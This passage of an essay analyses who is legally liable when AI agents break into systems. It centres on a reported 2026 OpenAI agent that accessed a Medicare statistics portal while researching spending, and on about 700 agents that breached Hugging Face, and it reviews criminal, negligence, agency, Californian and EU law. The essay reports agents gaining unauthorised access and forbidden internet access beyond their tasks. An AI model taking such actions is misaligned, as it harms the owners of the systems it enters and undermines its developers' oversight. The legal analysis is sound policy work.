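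If the wording itself protects companies, readers should blame the company less when they read that the agent "decided", even though the facts are the same. If omission protects companies, readers should blame the company less when they aren't told that an approval step was missing, whatever the wording. Both could be true, and the wording might matter only when readers know nothing about the company's own failings.

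The experiment would need many more people than Petersen and Almor had. Their participants' ratings of the company had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that much variation, a study needs roughly 330 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of wording. To have the same chance of detecting whether mentioning the approval step changes the effect of wording by five points, it would need about 660 people in each of the four groups.

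Half the participants should be able to blame the agent, the user or the company, and the other half only the user or the company. Comparing the two groups would show how much the company benefits when people can blame the agent. The researchers could then have groups of twelve argue over the same reports before deciding, since one juror who asks why nobody had to approve the deletion might change the others' minds.

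## Who answers in law when a machine breaks in

The mock jurors in these experiments could blame a machine, but a court cannot punish a machine or make it pay. Unless the court can find a person or company to hold responsible, nobody will answer for the harm. Australia's government faced this problem in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get non-public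 data from another agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, 54 of them before OpenAI noticed and 30 afterwards. He points out that OpenAI's representatives had coordinated announcements with ministers' offices, so they already knew how to reach them.

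The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent attacks. The company admitted that it should have handled its response better, but its delay is not obviously a crime. It described the break-in itself, which might be one, as "actions we did not intend" by its models.

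In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable. He thought OpenAI could have prevented the hack simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have worked for the hacking exercises that led to the Hugging Face breach, but an agent researching public spending presumably needed to visit websites. Dana McKay of RMIT University called "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, thought a prosecution would be very difficult.

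No charges had followed the breach by early December. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post, cites the Guardian as reporting that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that OpenAI had been constructive since it first disclosed the breach, but that the timing and method of disclosure were inadequate.

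### Whose intent counts

Most computer-crime laws were written when a break-in required a person who intended it. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor has to prove that a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, intended to cause it and knew it was unauthorised. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, warns that intention could be hard to prove when an AI model acts on its own. A defence lawyer could also question whether the data were "restricted", since that word covers only data behind an access control and the agent had entered through a public interface.

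*United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal over the Morris worm, is the best-known ruling on what a defendant must intend. The American statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the losses. The appeal court disagreed, because Congress had attached the word "intentionally" to the access and removed an earlier state-of-mind requirement from the part about damage. His sentence of probation, community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

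The ruling removes the need to prove intended harm, but prosecuting an AI company would still require proof of intended access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though he did not mean to crash them. In the Medicare case, by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company meant the agent to break into anything. After the ruling, Congress divided the American offence according to whether the damage was intentional, reckless or neither, but each version still requires a person to have deliberately sent harmful code or gained access.

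*Morris* does settle the narrower point that a person can be guilty of breaking into machines he did not pick himself. The worm found its own targets, and Morris could not have listed them, but he had meant it to enter machines like them. The same reasoning would apply to the hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025. They chose the purpose, so it would not matter in court that Claude did most of the work.

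The necessary intent is much harder to find when the agent chooses the break-in as a means to an innocent end. The person who gave it the task is like a client who asks a private detective for some figures, which the detective then burgles an office to get. The client is guilty only if he wanted or knowingly helped the burglary, but the police can charge the detective. If the detective is an AI agent and the client is innocent, there is nobody left to charge. As Hattie put it, an agent "has no legal personality", so in law it cannot hold intent or knowledge. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent wrote that it was authorised to touch only the target server. That would be damning evidence against a human, but a prosecutor could use the agent's statement only to show what happened, not to prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised.

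The company could also be held responsible. Australian law is unusually helpful to prosecutors because the Criminal Code lets them attribute intention to a company if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Under the Code, a person also intends a result if she knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If a company knows that one agent run in 10,000 breaks into somebody's system and it starts 30,000 runs, it should expect about three break-ins, with a 95% chance of at least one. A prosecutor could argue that the company intended them in the Code's sense.

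But a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and nobody thinks it intends the deaths. Recklessness or negligence describes the AI company's fault better, but neither is enough for section 478.1. The argument would also require proof that the company knew the rate. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily. This is evidence of poor oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone knew agents would break into government websites.

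### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The Australian review recommended that the government consider a new offence to fill this gap. A company responsible for developing an AI model would be guilty if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the offence would be the first of its kind in the world. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

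The proposal puts the fault on the organisation. Prosecutors would have to show that it failed to take precautions a reasonable company would have taken, but not that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for an associate's bribe unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But that offence rests on a crime committed by a person, whereas an agent's break-in is not a crime unless somebody intended it, so the new law would need its own definition of "harmful conduct".

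In *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh says that no current offence covers harm caused by an AI when no human was negligent or intended it, and he questions whether criminal law can hold companies accountable for unpredictable behaviour. If anything, he understates the gap, because even a grossly negligent company does not commit the unauthorised access offence. His doubt about unpredictable behaviour is reasonable, but the proposed offence partly answers it, since a company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent however unpredictably its model behaved.

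The wording that the review proposed has a narrower scope than the problem. It covers the company that developed the model, so a careless customer who gave someone else's agent too much access would escape. The review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, which would be easier to prove. For example, if the law required a company to report a break-in within a few days, a court would need to know only when the company found out and when it reported. In the Medicare case, this would reach the 30 days between discovery and notice, for which nobody can blame the agent. (OpenAI reportedly did use AI to help write the email.)

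### Suing for negligence

A victim who wants money can sue instead, usually for negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. A negligence claim can therefore rest on several of the attributions that criminal law cannot use. The careless party could be an engineer who set the permissions, a developer who skipped a test or a company that ignored an alarm. The machine's behaviour matters only as something a careful person should have guarded against.

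Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. This test also answers Andreas Matthias's claim that nobody can be responsible for what they could not predict. OpenAI could say that in June 2026 no agent was known to have broken into a foreign government's website, but one of its teams had already seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. Later defendants will have less of an excuse. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will see break-ins by agents as foreseeable risks and will expect companies that use agents to have reasonable protections. The Australian review states that more incidents are likely, and a claimant's lawyer could cite it to show that a later break-in was foreseeable.

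Proving a recoverable loss is a harder obstacle in many security cases. The Medicare agent injured nobody and apparently destroyed nothing. Officials had to investigate, but when Stone asked, nobody could tell him how much staff time that had taken. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage. Stone adds that AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs, and he wants the law to require them to disclose it.

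A defendant can also point to the victim's carelessness. Mark Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "Downstream Principle" that could support this defence. Under the principle, whoever receives a request is responsible for accepting it. A company that lets a model's advice control its tools is therefore responsible for acting on that advice, and the tools' settings are responsible for allowing access. The principle works fairly well among businesses that have agreed to deal with one another. Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, and notes that terms and conditions often move much of the risk to the user.

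The principle, if applied to a break-in, would put part of the blame on Services Australia because its server accepted the agent's instructions. The portal did have a vulnerability, and fixing it was the agency's job. But Services Australia had not agreed to any terms with OpenAI or chosen to deal with an agent. The flaw might reduce the damages the agency could recover, but it did not give anyone permission to enter.

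### When a company answers for its agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Courts often hold them liable even when the employee used a forbidden method to do the assigned job. A software agent that breaks into a statistics portal to find the spending figures it was asked for fits this pattern closely.

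If courts extended the rule to AI agents, a victim would not have to prove that the company was careless. But the rule makes an employer liable only when an employee has committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary that American judges often rely on, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could reach much the same result by treating the AI agent's act as the company's own, though the victim might then have to prove that the company was at fault.

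In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a bereavement fare. The tribunal called the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

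The tribunal in *Moffatt* clearly rejected machine agency as an excuse, but the decision is a weak precedent for break-ins. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning also depended on the relationship between an airline and a customer who had good reason to rely on the information on its website. The owner of a hacked server has usually had no dealings with the company whose agent attacked it. A judge would have to base a duty of care on something else, probably the danger of running a capable agent on the open internet.

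The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute used against Morris, also lets some American victims of hacking sue for damages. But it excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a claimant would have to show that somebody intended the access. Like the criminal offence, it works against someone who sends an agent to attack, but is of little use against someone whose carelessness lets an agent break in.

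### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's Assembly Bill 316 has applied since January 2026. If a claimant alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This does not make the defendant automatically liable, because the claimant still has to prove her case. The defendant can also still use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

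Suppose a coding agent erases a clinic's records, though its developer had run 100,000 tests in which nothing similar happened. Under AB 316, the developer cannot deny responsibility by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It can still argue that a careful company would not have foreseen the deletion, and offer the tests as evidence. Lawyers will probably recast much of what they would once have argued about the agent's autonomy as an argument about foreseeability.

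The clinic could fairly reply that even with no failures in 100,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about three in 100,000 (at 95% confidence). If customers start ten million runs a year, that could mean up to about 300 deletions. The developer's tests show that a deletion was unlikely in any one run, but a developer with so many customers could still have had reason to expect one. A court will have to decide whether to consider the risk per run or the number of deletions expected across all customers.

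Under American causation law, a later act by somebody else can free an earlier wrongdoer from liability if the act was independent and unexpected enough. A developer that described its own agent's decision as such an act would be raising the forbidden defence in another form, and a judge should reject it. But the developer could fairly point out that the clinic had given the agent permission to delete live records, because people made that decision.

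AB 316 rules out the defendant's excuse that the AI acted on its own, but it does not determine how to divide the fault between the developer and the user. Jurors in California could disagree about who should take on the AI's share, as the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues did. The statute applies only to civil claims, so it would not have helped a prosecutor in a case like the Medicare breach.

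### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive puts responsibility on manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

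Three rules in the directive bear directly on security failures. A maker cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from its own software update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product defective if the maker refuses. This rule is almost the opposite of the English presumption that computers work, and it gives companies much less to gain from controlling the records.

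The directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 breaches, even if the breaches had happened later and in Europe. Only natural persons can claim under it, which excludes companies like Hugging Face and agencies like Services Australia. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. It probably does not cover a research agent that its maker never puts on the market or into service. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

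### Making the machine itself answerable

Some people propose making the AI itself a legal person, which does not require believing that machines have minds. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, make contracts and appear in court, and the law could in principle let an AI agent do the same. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. A victim could then claim compensation from the machine's own fund without having to work out which of many developers and users was at fault.

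Burgess expects the change to come in stages. An agent might first count as an artifact, then as a minor, and later as a responsible individual. The middle stage could leave victims worse off, because under the common law parents are generally not liable for a child's wrongs unless they were negligent. If courts treated agents like children, an owner who had supervised carefully might pay nothing.

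More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea in 2018, and the Commission did not propose such a status. Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a strong objection in "Of, For, and By the People" (2017), which is that companies could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose a company puts £1 million into an agent's account and the agent does £20 million of damage. If the agent alone is liable, its victims recover 5% of their losses. Ordinary companies can also be too poor to pay, but they have directors whom a court can disqualify or imprison.

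Punishing the agent would achieve little, because its maker could delete it and start another copy. It is also unclear whether the legal "person" would be the agent or the model it runs on. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on one model, so a court could have 700 defendants, or a single defendant with other copies doing useful work elsewhere.

Compulsory insurance could provide most of what supporters of legal personhood for machines want. Many countries require drivers to have insurance, so an injured pedestrian can usually recover money without the car being a legal person. A law could require the same of anyone who runs a powerful agent, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless owners more. The case for legal personhood is stronger when an agent keeps running after its owner is gone, but even then a legal power to seize the agent's funds might be enough.

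### The decisions still to come

The European Commission may be the first to test how far a developer is legally responsible for its research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), the Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research.

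The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. This fits OpenAI's unreleased research model much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI can argue that it meant its test to stay inside a simulated environment, and the Commission can reply that the agents ended up in another company's live systems. If intention decides this, a company with poor containment would keep the exclusion as long as it had meant to contain its agents, which would be a strange result for a safety law.

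Timing is another obstacle, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only on 2 August. The makers' duties had already applied for almost a year, so the Commission could argue that it may punish earlier breaches or ones that continued into August. OpenAI would surely contest this. A fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it would go to the public budget and not to Hugging Face.

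For civil claims, the most useful decision would be a Californian ruling on whether AB 316 lets defendants use evidence of an agent's unpredictability to show that a harm was unforeseeable. If judges admit such evidence freely, the statute will change how companies word their defences more than it changes the outcomes of cases. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

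Australia's government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government will also create a safety regulator. The government has accepted the review's recommendation on criminal law, which commits it only to considering the new offence. If it goes ahead, Parliament will have to decide whether the offence covers customers as well as developers, what counts as a reasonable step, and whether the law applies to agents that a company runs only for its own research. The Medicare agent was one of these, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.
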